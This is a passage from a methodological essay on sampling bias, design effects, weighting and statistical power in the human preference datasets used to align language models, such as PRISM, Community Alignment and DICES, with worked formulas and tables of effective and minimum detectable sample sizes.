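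| Materials | Survey questions, prompts, responses and screenshots | Prompts and responses | Labelling instructions |

PRISM scores well on these items and on most of the others. It reports the dates, pay, quality checks, rebalancing method and limitations. The main gap is the participation rate. PRISM reports how many workers were eligible and how many completed the survey, but not how many saw the study and skipped it.

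Community Alignment scores well on materials and size. Balancing its raters makes groups easier to compare, but does not by itself make the Indian raters representative of India's population. Only the separate YouGov survey has nationally representative samples.

By the standards of survey research, InstructGPT rates well on how OpenAI selected its raters but poorly on who they were, though OpenAI never presented them as a sample of any population.

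### Why 100,000 volunteers can be worth 25 people

It is tempting to think that a large enough sample makes up for poor recruitment. In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows why it often does not. For any sample, the gap between its average and the population's average is exactly

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{population}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

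Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and exactly half of them prefer response A to response B. On a voting website, 1.2% of those who prefer A take part, but only 0.8% of those who prefer B. The site collects 60,000 votes for A and 40,000 for B, and reports that 60% of users prefer A. The sampling fraction is 0.01, σ is 0.5 and ρ is only 0.0201, a correlation far too small for anyone to notice. The identity gives

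$$0.0201 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 = 0.10,$$

which is the error of 10 percentage points. The usual confidence interval for 100,000 votes would run from 59.7% to 60.3%. It would exclude the true figure of 50% with great apparent certainty. A random sample of just 25 people would have a typical error of 10 points, so these 100,000 volunteers are worth about 25 randomly chosen people. If the site became twice as popular with both groups, it would have 200,000 votes and would still report 60%.

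Comparisons between groups are sometimes safer than this, because a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. If northerners and southerners both volunteer in this lopsided way, the site's estimate is 60% for each region, which correctly shows no difference. But if only northerners do, the estimates are 60% in the north and 50% in the south, even though the two regions have identical preferences. Imperfect samples can therefore support a claim about group differences, but only if selection works the same way in both groups. That assumption is hard to defend for, say, Americans and Nigerians on a British crowdwork platform, because joining is much more unusual in one country than in the other.

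### Bogus and AI-generated answers

Some volunteers do not answer sincerely. Pew estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in and crowdsourced surveys gave bogus answers, compared with about 1% in panels recruited by address. The problem is worse in some groups. In a 2022 Pew survey of an opt-in sample, 12% of adults under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share is about 0%.

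Bogus answers can therefore create group differences. Suppose 70% of both young and old people prefer response A, but 12% of the young raters choose at random. The young group's figure falls to 67.6%, and in a large enough study the 2.4-point age difference would be statistically significant. Rating scales are more vulnerable to bogus answers than forced choices, because a respondent who approves of everything raises a group's average score but cannot pick both of two responses.

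AI has made insincere answers easier to produce. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are trick questions meant to catch careless respondents. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) raises the same concern about freely available agents. Some checks still catch most AI agents. In a March 2026 study by Çelebi and colleagues, cited in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based check, compared with 17% of 240 attempts by AI agents.

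These tests show what agents can do, not how often people use them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured ChatGPT use directly. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly, and matched them by time to 712,930 study submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable increase over the period. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35%. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see, or lower, because the sample excluded people who rarely use ChatGPT.

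Sehgal and colleagues also cite an estimate that fully automated agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. The estimate's lead researcher works for Prolific, so outside confirmation would be useful.

At these rates, AI assistance is a minor threat to group comparisons. If 1% of answers in both groups come from the same chatbot, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 9.9. But people often used AI for the kinds of answers that preference datasets collect. More than half of the assisted submissions used it for a subjective answer such as an attitude or preference, and about half involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended text. Kirk and colleagues also checked only text. They asked PRISM's raters not to use AI and found no AI text in 100 passages of their writing, but this cannot show whether raters used AI to choose their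 ratings.

Of the 408 workers, 21 produced 64% of the assisted submissions, so one such worker could noticeably affect the results for a group of 30. Researchers had paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a recorded payment decision and came from studies whose instructions clearly banned AI.

Some companies now openly sell AI-generated respondents. AAPOR's *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) says that such "synthetic samples" are not research participants. It also says that researchers must label these samples clearly and must not describe AI-generated data alone as a poll or survey.

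### What weighting can and cannot repair

The standard correction for an unbalanced sample is post-stratification, which gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose half of a population is under 45, but a sample of 1,000 has 800 people under 45 and 200 older ones. Each younger person gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each older person a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 60% of the younger people and 40% of the older ones prefer response A, the unweighted preference for A is 56% and the weighted preference is 50%.

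This correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now leans heavily on 200 people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple approximation of the cost: weighting multiplies the variance by

$$1 + \text{CV}^2,$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example CV² is 0.5625, so the 1,000 people give about as much precision as 1,000/1.5625, or 640, would without weights.

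No matter how much data there is, weighting also cannot represent people who are missing from the sample, such as Asian women aged 45 to 54 in PRISM, and it assumes that the older people in the sample think like those outside it. Romberg and colleagues found a reason to doubt this kind of assumption. Workers who said they would probably join a panel shared with AI had a more favourable attitude to AI than those who probably would not, scoring 3.63 against 3.13 on average. They were also further to the right politically and more often male, but no better educated, so weighting such a panel by education would not correct its skew towards people who favour AI.

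The most common kind of weighting may not change a group comparison. Weighting by age, for example, gives everyone in an age group the same weight, so each group's average and the difference between young and old stay the same. To improve the comparison, an analyst has to correct the make-up of each age group separately, for example by education or region, which requires enough raters in each subgroup.

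Machine-learning researchers typically do not weight their raters, according to Eckman and colleagues. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) are an exception. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, they used sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies, to draw panels from the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons. The panels resembled American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet the quotas for these characteristics had 145 members.

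The researchers trained one version of a Llama model on a single panel's preferences and another on all the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by their chance of selection in the lottery. They compared both with a version trained on all of PRISM without weights. GPT-5.2 judged the versions' answers to 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. The weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the version trained on the panel beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

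The gain from weighting is small, and demographics may explain only part of it. The weighted version also gave each rater equal influence before applying the weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to raters who supplied more comparisons.

The panel's larger gain is harder to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted training objective equals the average over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, but they trained on only one, so the gain may partly reflect those particular 145 people. It may also reflect the training schedule, which went through the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times but the full 57,750 only twice. The panel version still came first after a shorter schedule, with a somewhat smaller lead over some rivals. The confidence intervals come from resampling the judge's rankings, not the raters, so they do not include the variation from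 drawing a different panel.

The panel also shows that demographic quotas can miss nationality. Its 145 members roughly matched Americans in age, religion and marital status, but only 56 came from PRISM's American study. Another 27 came from the British one, and most of the rest came from other countries. If nationality affects what people want from AI, as many papers claim, this panel is a poor guide to what Americans want.

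### Whether raters are supposed to represent anyone

Developers can reasonably reply that many raters are hired to apply a company's guidelines, so those raters don't need to be a representative sample, just as a newspaper's copy editors don't.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, and whether this reply works depends on the role. Under "extension", raters stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would. Under "evidence", they supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. Under "authority", their judgments count because they represent the public, much like those of a jury or a small legislature. InstructGPT is a clear case of extension. Its developers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Hiring people who agree with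 the researchers makes sense for that purpose.

This defence is sound for a training dataset, but it means the data can't support later claims about populations or the differences between them. If OpenAI selected both its Filipino and its American raters for agreement with its researchers, similar ratings would not show that Filipinos and Americans want similar things, and different ratings might only show that one group had understood the instructions better.

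Many projects also fall between these roles. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm they should apply. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, but it discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Ratings collected this way mix personal taste with company policy in unknown proportions, and the mixture may differ between groups.

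The reply does not apply to PRISM, because Kirk and colleagues gave raters no guidelines on what makes a response good and wanted their own views. To test whether the choice of raters matters in practice, they repeatedly drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American and British samples, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the whole sample less well. In the American data, groups of 100 men also picked models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole sample slightly better but its non-white members worse.

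## How many independent opinions stand behind the number of ratings

Even when the raters are a perfect random sample, their ratings carry less information than the same number of independent ratings would, because each rater usually supplies many. If ten people give 100 ratings each, the dataset has 1,000 rows, but a harsh rater is harsh in 100 of them, and a rater who dislikes long answers marks long answers down every time.

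### The design effect

Suppose that rating *j* from rater *i* is the sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + u_i + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the population's average rating, *u* is the distance between this rater's own average and the population's, and *e* is whatever is particular to one judgment. The term *u* is the same in all of a rater's ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from it:

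$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

The ICC also equals the correlation between two ratings by the same person. At an ICC of 0, one person's ratings are no more alike than ratings from different people, and at 1, a second rating from the same person adds no information.

If *N* raters give *m* ratings each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Nm}.$$

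If *Nm* different people had given one rating each, it would be

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}{Nm}.$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

$$\frac{m\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2} = 1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}$$

The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. With an ICC of 0.10, the design effect for the ten people above is 1 + 99 × 0.10, or 10.9, so their 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 92 independent ones. Doubling the ratings from the same ten people would raise the effective sample size only to 96, while adding ten more people with 100 ratings each would raise it to 183.

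However many ratings each person gives, the effective sample size has a ceiling:

$$\frac{Nm}{1 + (m-1) \times \text{ICC}} < \frac{N}{\text{ICC}}$$

This holds for any ICC between 0 and 1, because *m* × ICC is smaller than 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC. With ten people and an ICC of 0.10, the ceiling is 100.

The ceiling is low when ratings are very similar. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to ratings from language models that rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

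### How alike one person's ratings are

The best available figures for preference data come from *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original raters back after two years. Each person talked to four models on four occasions and scored every conversation from 0 to 100. The ICC of these scores was between 0.22 and 0.25, depending on how the researchers handled technical errors. In one analysis, raters' average scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, and each rater's scores had a standard deviation of about 22 points around their own average.

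The same people also picked their favourite of the four models' opening replies, and these choices were much less consistent than their scores. The ICC for whether they chose one particular model was 0.06 on the underlying scale that logistic regression assumes, or roughly 0.03 for the yes-or-no choices themselves. A lower ICC makes sense because a rater's general generosity affects scores but not choices.

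The ICC also depends on what raters judge. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 people rated the quality of about 17 texts each, and the ICC was about 0.08. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), raters scored computer code against a fixed rubric, and differences between raters accounted for less than 0.1% of the variance. In one evaluation programme reported in *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers differed in severity when they judged matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but hardly at all when they recorded an event, such as a frozen video.

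Preference judgments are closer to matters of degree, and they may be more consistent on some subjects than PRISM-X suggests. A devout rater might pick faith-based answers much more reliably than anyone picks a particular model, so 0.03 could be too low for choices between values.

### What the datasets are worth

The next table applies the formula to three datasets. The 28 raters supplied most of Anthropic's helpful-harmless feedback, and their column shows the ceiling. The other columns assume that everyone in a dataset made the same number of comparisons, about 19 each in PRISM and 65 in Community Alignment, based on Zhang and colleagues' counts.

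| ICC | Basis | Anthropic's 28 main raters | PRISM: 27,172 comparisons, 1,396 raters | Community Alignment: 233,319 comparisons, 3,603 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Measured for choices in PRISM-X, converted | 933 | 17,500 | 80,000 |
| 0.05 | Assumed | 560 | 14,100 | 56,000 |
| 0.10 | Assumed | 280 | 9,500 | 32,000 |

Anthropic's dataset contains 169,352 comparisons. If the 28 raters made 80% of them, each made more than 4,800 on average. At an ICC of 0.10, those roughly 135,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 280 independent ones, and another million from the same people would add almost nothing.

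Repeated ratings from the same person reduce PRISM's effective sample size more when an analysis uses scores instead of choices. PRISM contains 68,371 scores, about 49 per rater. At the measured ICC of 0.22, these are worth about 5,900 independent scores. This is probably an overestimate, because raters scored several replies within each conversation, and scores from the same conversation are likely to be more alike than scores from different ones.

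Unequal workloads reduce the effective sample size further. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) follows Kish in using the average workload as a reasonable approximation for *m*, but the approximation fails when a few people give most of the ratings. Suppose 100 raters produce 10,000 ratings and the ICC is 0.10. If everyone gives 100 ratings, the effective sample size is 917. If ten people give 910 each and the other 90 give ten each, it falls to 119, because the average rating now depends mainly on those ten people. Averaging each person's ratings first, then averaging the 100 results with equal weight, would raise it to about 550.

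Community Alignment probably has no such extreme concentration, since the median rater made 67 comparisons and the mean is 65. But if the standard deviation of comparisons per rater were half the mean, the 32,000 in the table would fall to about 26,000.

Different raters' judgments can also be correlated if the raters work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, imagine 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 who share a vendor, a region and similar material. If ratings within a cluster correlate at 0.10 and everyone gives one rating, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.10 is an illustration, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation for RLHF raters. Such correlation would matter a great deal for comparisons between countries. If one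 vendor supplied all the Indian raters and another all the American ones, no formula could separate the effect of the vendor from that of the country.

### Prompts are a sample too

Researchers rarely want to know only how people judge the particular prompts in a dataset. They want to draw conclusions about prompts in general, so the choice of prompts adds its own sampling error. If *N* raters all judge the same *K* prompts, the variance of the overall average becomes

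$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}.$$

Adding raters shrinks the first and last terms but does not change the middle one. *Validated Intraclass Correlation Statistics to Test Item Performance Models* (2010) presents the same decomposition for psychology experiments in which participants respond to a sample of items.

When two groups are compared, the middle term reflects how much the gap between them varies from prompt to prompt. A prompt that produces poor answers lowers both groups' ratings, so its effect cancels when both groups judge it, but the gap may still be wide on some prompts and absent on others. Suppose the gap between northerners and southerners averages 5 percentage points over all prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts. With five prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives the estimated gap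 a standard error of 4.5 points, even if millions of people take part. With 60 prompts, the number in Zhang and colleagues' YouGov survey, it would be 1.3 points.

A large gap between groups on a single item may not hold across a dataset. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed 101,286 judgments that 252 people made of 1,340 conversations, using data from Google's DICES project. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed. Of the raters who saw it, 36% of the 25 white raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about 7 to 61 percentage points, so the gap is probably real for this conversation. Across all the conversations, the researchers found no clear difference by ethnicity alone once they held other characteristics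 constant, but they did find differences for some combinations of ethnicity and gender.

To separate the effects of raters from those of prompts, several people have to judge the same prompt, and each person has to judge several prompts. Zhang and colleagues list only one rater per prompt for both PRISM and Anthropic's dataset, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. When everyone writes their own prompts, a rater with low scores may be harsh or may have asked difficult questions. The ICC of 0.22 in PRISM-X may likewise reflect differences between raters, between their prompts, or both, because its participants also wrote their own prompts.

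*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) has the same problem. It compares Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, and finds that the variance of win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as high in Chatbot Arena. But prompts in Chatbot Arena almost never repeat, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. Lee also tested whether correlated judgments widened the margins of error and found a negligible effect. However, the test grouped votes by prompt, so there was almost no correlation within groups to detect, and it provides no evidence about correlation between one person's votes.

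### Allowing for both in an analysis

Ordinary regression treats every rating as independent, so its confidence intervals are too narrow when raters and prompts recur. Homan and colleagues used a model with crossed random effects instead:

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \text{rater}_i + \text{conversation}_j + \text{group effects} + \text{error}$$

The model gives each rater and each conversation its own adjustment. These effects are "crossed" because each rater scores multiple conversations and each conversation is scored by multiple raters. The model also estimates how widely the adjustments vary, and a group difference must be distinguishable from the variation between individual raters. Without any demographic information, the two sets of adjustments accounted for 59% of the variance in the safety ratings.

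The model can also let the group difference vary between conversations. Homan and colleagues describe this option, but the models they report don't use it for ethnicity, so their intervals leave out the kind of uncertainty in the north–south example. With 1,340 conversations, the omission probably has little effect on the average difference, but with five it would be serious.

These models need enough raters to estimate how much raters vary. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this using simulated data in which three language models act as raters. The estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Three raters, human or artificial, are too few to establish whether severity matters.

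Resampling avoids many of the model's assumptions. In a rater-level bootstrap, the analyst draws raters at random with replacement, keeps all the ratings of everyone drawn, and recalculates the group difference. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which people took part. Resampling individual ratings would treat ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, making the result look more certain than it is.

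To account for variation between prompts as well, an analyst can resample raters and prompts independently and keep the ratings where the two samples intersect. The statistician Art Owen named this the pigeonhole bootstrap in 2007. Standard errors clustered by participant, which Kirk and colleagues used for the opening choices in PRISM-X, serve the same purpose as the rater-level bootstrap. All three methods require rater IDs, which HUMAINE's public file lacks, so an outside analyst cannot apply them to it.

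### Dividing a budget between raters and items

A team that can afford 10,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 10,000 items or 100 people about each of 100 items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this choice by simulation in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They fitted statistical distributions to real datasets, including one of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. They used these distributions to simulate human ratings, the outputs of a model with exactly the same distribution as the human ratings, and the outputs of a slightly distorted copy of that model. They checked how much data a significance test needed to tell the two models apart.

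The best way to split a fixed budget between items and raters per item depended on the metric. Mean absolute error measures how far a model's average rating of each item lies from the human average. On this metric, 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each, or 25,000 ratings in all, and putting more of the budget into raters per item generally helped. The "wins" metric counts the items on which one model comes closer to the human average than the other. Adding items helped more on this metric, because a small error in an item's average often doesn't change which model wins.

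This simulation treated ratings of different items as independent, as if no rater judged more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption by resampling real ratings. Their DICES data contained 350 conversations, each judged by the same 123 people. In one version, they drew a set of raters and kept it for all the conversations. In the other, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which broke the link between one person's ratings. They did something similar with the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. For a distorted model with 30% of its responses changed, the table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the best number of raters per item at that budget.

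| Data and metric | Raters per item, link broken | Raters per item, link kept | Total ratings, link broken | Total ratings, link kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, mean absolute error | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 40 | 40 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, wins | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 9 | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 1 | 1 | 500 | 2,500 |

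(Accuracy is the share of items on which the most common label from the model matches the most common human label.)

Tracking which rater gave each rating made results less certain, even where the best number of raters stayed the same. For accuracy on DICES, the p-value at 5,000 ratings rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The best number of raters for mean absolute error may also be higher than 100, the largest number Pandita and colleagues tested.

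Evidence from machine translation favours rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators and used them to simulate repeated evaluations. Rankings of translation systems were more stable when one translator rated each document than when two translators rated half as many documents. These professionals marked specific errors under detailed guidelines, so they probably differed less than people who say which answer they like. The simulations reused the same six or seven translators for each language pair, so they could not show how much a new set of people would change the rankings.

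All three studies compare models, and none tests for a difference between groups of raters. Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups to future work. When the same people judge two models, much of each person's harshness cancels out. Riley and colleagues found that rankings were far more stable when one translator judged every system's version of a document, roughly twice as stable for English to German. Harshness does not cancel in a comparison between Indians and Americans, because each person belongs to only one group.

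For group comparisons, a fixed budget usually buys more information when more people each do fewer ratings. At an ICC of 0.10, 10,000 ratings from 100 people are equivalent to about 920 independent ratings, while 10,000 from 1,000 people are equivalent to about 5,300. Recruiting, screening and training ten times as many people costs more, which is one reason datasets so often rely on a small group of prolific raters.

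## The smallest group difference each dataset could detect

A comparison needs more raters to detect a smaller difference. Thirty people from each party could show that one party almost always prefers response A and the other almost never does, but they could not tell apart a 55% preference for A in one party and a 50% preference in the other. Most of the group differences that papers discuss are closer to this smaller size.

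### From a difference to a number of raters

An estimated difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples would give estimates above that threshold, so the study would have 50% power. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) also uses this figure.

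For a comparison of two group averages, this requirement gives

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of raters in each group, σ is the standard deviation between raters, and δ is the true difference between the two groups' averages. The significance level is α, and β is the probability of missing the difference, so the power is 1 − β. The two *z* values are points on the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. Since *d* is δ divided by σ, the formula reduces to about 15.7/*d*².

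For two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the variance comes from the proportions themselves:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% requires 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385 people per group. Detecting a difference between 55% and 50% requires about 1,560 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

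### Minimum detectable differences

The same arithmetic run backwards shows what an existing dataset can detect. With *n*₁ raters in one group and *n*₂ in the other, the minimum detectable difference is

$$d = 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}}$$

in standard deviations of raters' averages. The next table applies it to the group counts given earlier and to three other sources of counts. For Sparrow, DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) gives percentages, which come to about 288 women and 240 men. The designers of DICES-350, the smaller part of Google's safety dataset, aimed for 120 American raters in 12 equal groups by age and ethnicity, according to *DICES Dataset* (2023). For Community Alignment, the table assumes an equal split of the 3,603 raters between the five countries.

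| Dataset | Comparison | Raters in each group | Minimum detectable *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | Men and women | 15 and 13 | 1.06 |
| DICES-350, as planned | Two ethnic groups | 30 and 30 | 0.72 |
| DICES-350, as planned | Two age-by-ethnicity groups | 10 and 10 | 1.25 |
| Sparrow | Women and men | 288 and 240 | 0.24 |
| PRISM | Born in the US and the UK | 338 and 292 | 0.22 |
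| PRISM | Born in the US and Asia | 338 and 60 | 0.39 |
| PRISM | Christians and Muslims | 487 and 31 | 0.52 |
| PRISM | Born in the US and India | 338 and 9 | 0.95 |
| Community Alignment | Two countries, all raters | 721 and 721 | 0.15 |
| Community Alignment | Two countries, balanced subsets | 443 and 443 | 0.19 |
| Zhang and colleagues' YouGov survey | Two countries | 3,000 and 3,000 | 0.07 |

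By convention, a *d* of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. PRISM can therefore detect a fairly small difference between Americans and Britons, but only a very large one between Americans and Indians. Adding more Americans would barely help, because the size of the smaller group limits what can be detected. Even an unlimited number of Americans would lower the last PRISM figure only from 0.95 to 0.93.

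The Community Alignment figures would not change much if the real split of raters between countries were uneven. With 300 raters in one country and 1,200 in another, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.18.

All of these minimums are best-case figures. The calculations assume that each group is a simple random sample of its population, that raters answer independently, that the spread between raters is the same in both groups, and that the analyst planned a single comparison and used no weights. They also leave out variation between prompts. The PRISM counts include the 104 people who never rated anything, which makes its minimums about 4% too low. For groups as small as Anthropic's, the normal distribution is only a rough approximation, and an exact calculation gives a minimum of about 1.10.

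The percentage-point difference that corresponds to a given *d* depends on how many choices each rater makes. If everyone chooses once between the same two responses, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so PRISM's *d* of 0.22 for Americans and Britons corresponds to 11 points, such as 61% against 50%. If everyone makes 19 comparable choices, as the average PRISM rater did, chance variation evens out within each rater, and raters' averages lie closer together. At the ICC of 0.03 from PRISM-X, their standard deviation would be about 0.14, and a *d* of 0.22 would correspond to about 3 points. On PRISM's 100-point scores, where raters' averages have a standard deviation of roughly 12, a *d* of 0.22 is just under 3 points, and the 0.95 for Americans and Indians is about 11.

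A minimum detectable difference is most useful for interpreting a null result. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters read scenarios and picked the preferable action, with ten raters per scenario and about 23,000 judgments in all. Their tendency to pick actions that showed a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. The paper takes this as a sign of some stability but recommends larger and more varied samples. If a characteristic split the 550 raters into halves, the minimum *d* would be 0.24. With about 42 judgments per rater and an ICC between 0.03 and 0.10, that is a gap of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the null result is fairly informative. For a minority of 5%, or about 28 raters, the minimum would be 6 to 9 points, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

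### Why a group difference takes more data than a preference

Researchers often size a study to find out whether people prefer A to B, then use the same data to ask whether groups differ. The second question is much harder. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, because the effect of showing A instead of B depends on who is looking. With ratings, the estimate is a difference between two differences:

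$$(\bar{y}_{A,\text{north}} - \bar{y}_{B,\text{north}}) - (\bar{y}_{A,\text{south}} - \bar{y}_{B,\text{south}})$$

A group's general generosity cancels out, at the cost of extra noise.

Suppose *N* people, half from each region, choose between A and B, and *s* is the standard deviation of a single choice. The overall share for A has a standard error of *s*/√*N*. The difference between the regions compares two shares, each based on half the people, so its standard error is

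$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{N/2} + \frac{s^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is twice as large. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives the same doubling for experiments in which each person sees only one of the two options. If the group difference is also half as large as the overall preference, it is four times smaller relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so matching the original power takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

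For example, if 60% of people prefer A, a study needs about 190 people to detect a difference from an even split. If the share is 62.5% in the north and 57.5% in the south, detecting that five-point gap takes about 3,000 people. The 190-person study would have about a 10% chance of detecting it.

The factor of 16 assumes that the difference is half the size of the preference, as Gelman explains in his 2023 post under the same title. If A's lead were 15 points in the north and 5 in the south, the gap would equal the average lead and the factor would be 4. With leads of 20 points and zero, the same sample size would be enough to detect both the preference and the difference. If northerners favoured A by as much as southerners favoured B, there would be no overall preference, but the difference between the regions would be comparatively easy to detect. Claims that cultures want opposite things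 are therefore easier to test than claims that one culture wants the same thing somewhat more than another.

Testing each group separately is a common shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the groups differ. Suppose 120 of 200 northerners choose A, which differs significantly from half, and 104 of 200 southerners do, which does not. The gap between the groups is 8 points with a margin of error of 9.7, so the data don't establish any difference between them, and it would be a mistake to report that only northerners prefer A. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many underpowered studies of interactions appear to succeed. By the blog's calculation, a study of 100 people has to grow to 800 to show that an effect is 70% weaker in a second group.

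### Testing many groups at once

The 5% error rate applies to one comparison. If an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that do not differ, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Preference datasets allow far more than 20 comparisons, because their raters fall into many groups and judge many models on several qualities. HUMAINE covers 22 demographic groups and 28 models. Testing each group against everyone else on each model would take 616 tests, and about 31 would be significant by chance even if no groups differed.

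Reporting the largest difference has the same effect as running many tests. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by region and highlighted that one version of Llama fell seven places among raters from Asia, while a Mistral model rose seven in Africa. They also drew random sets of 100 raters from all of PRISM and found that sampling alone added a lot of noise, with collective preference spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. The Asian group has at most 60 raters, so some model was bound to move several places by chance, whatever Asian raters think of Llama.

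The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests but reduces power. Comparing every pair of five countries makes ten tests, so each has to reach the 0.5% level. The multiplier in the formula then rises from 2.8 to 3.65, and Community Alignment's minimum detectable difference from 0.15 to 0.19. For 616 tests, the multiplier is about 4.8, and keeping the single-test minimum would take nearly three times as many raters. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false, is less strict and suits exploratory work better.

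No correction can account for comparisons that an analyst tried but did not report, or would have tried had the data looked different. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could have grouped their raters in endless ways, that other groupings might have given very different results, and that they were "under-powered to test so many sparse combinations". Merging small groups restores some power, but they note that this put Indigenous and Middle Eastern people in the same "Other" ethnic category.

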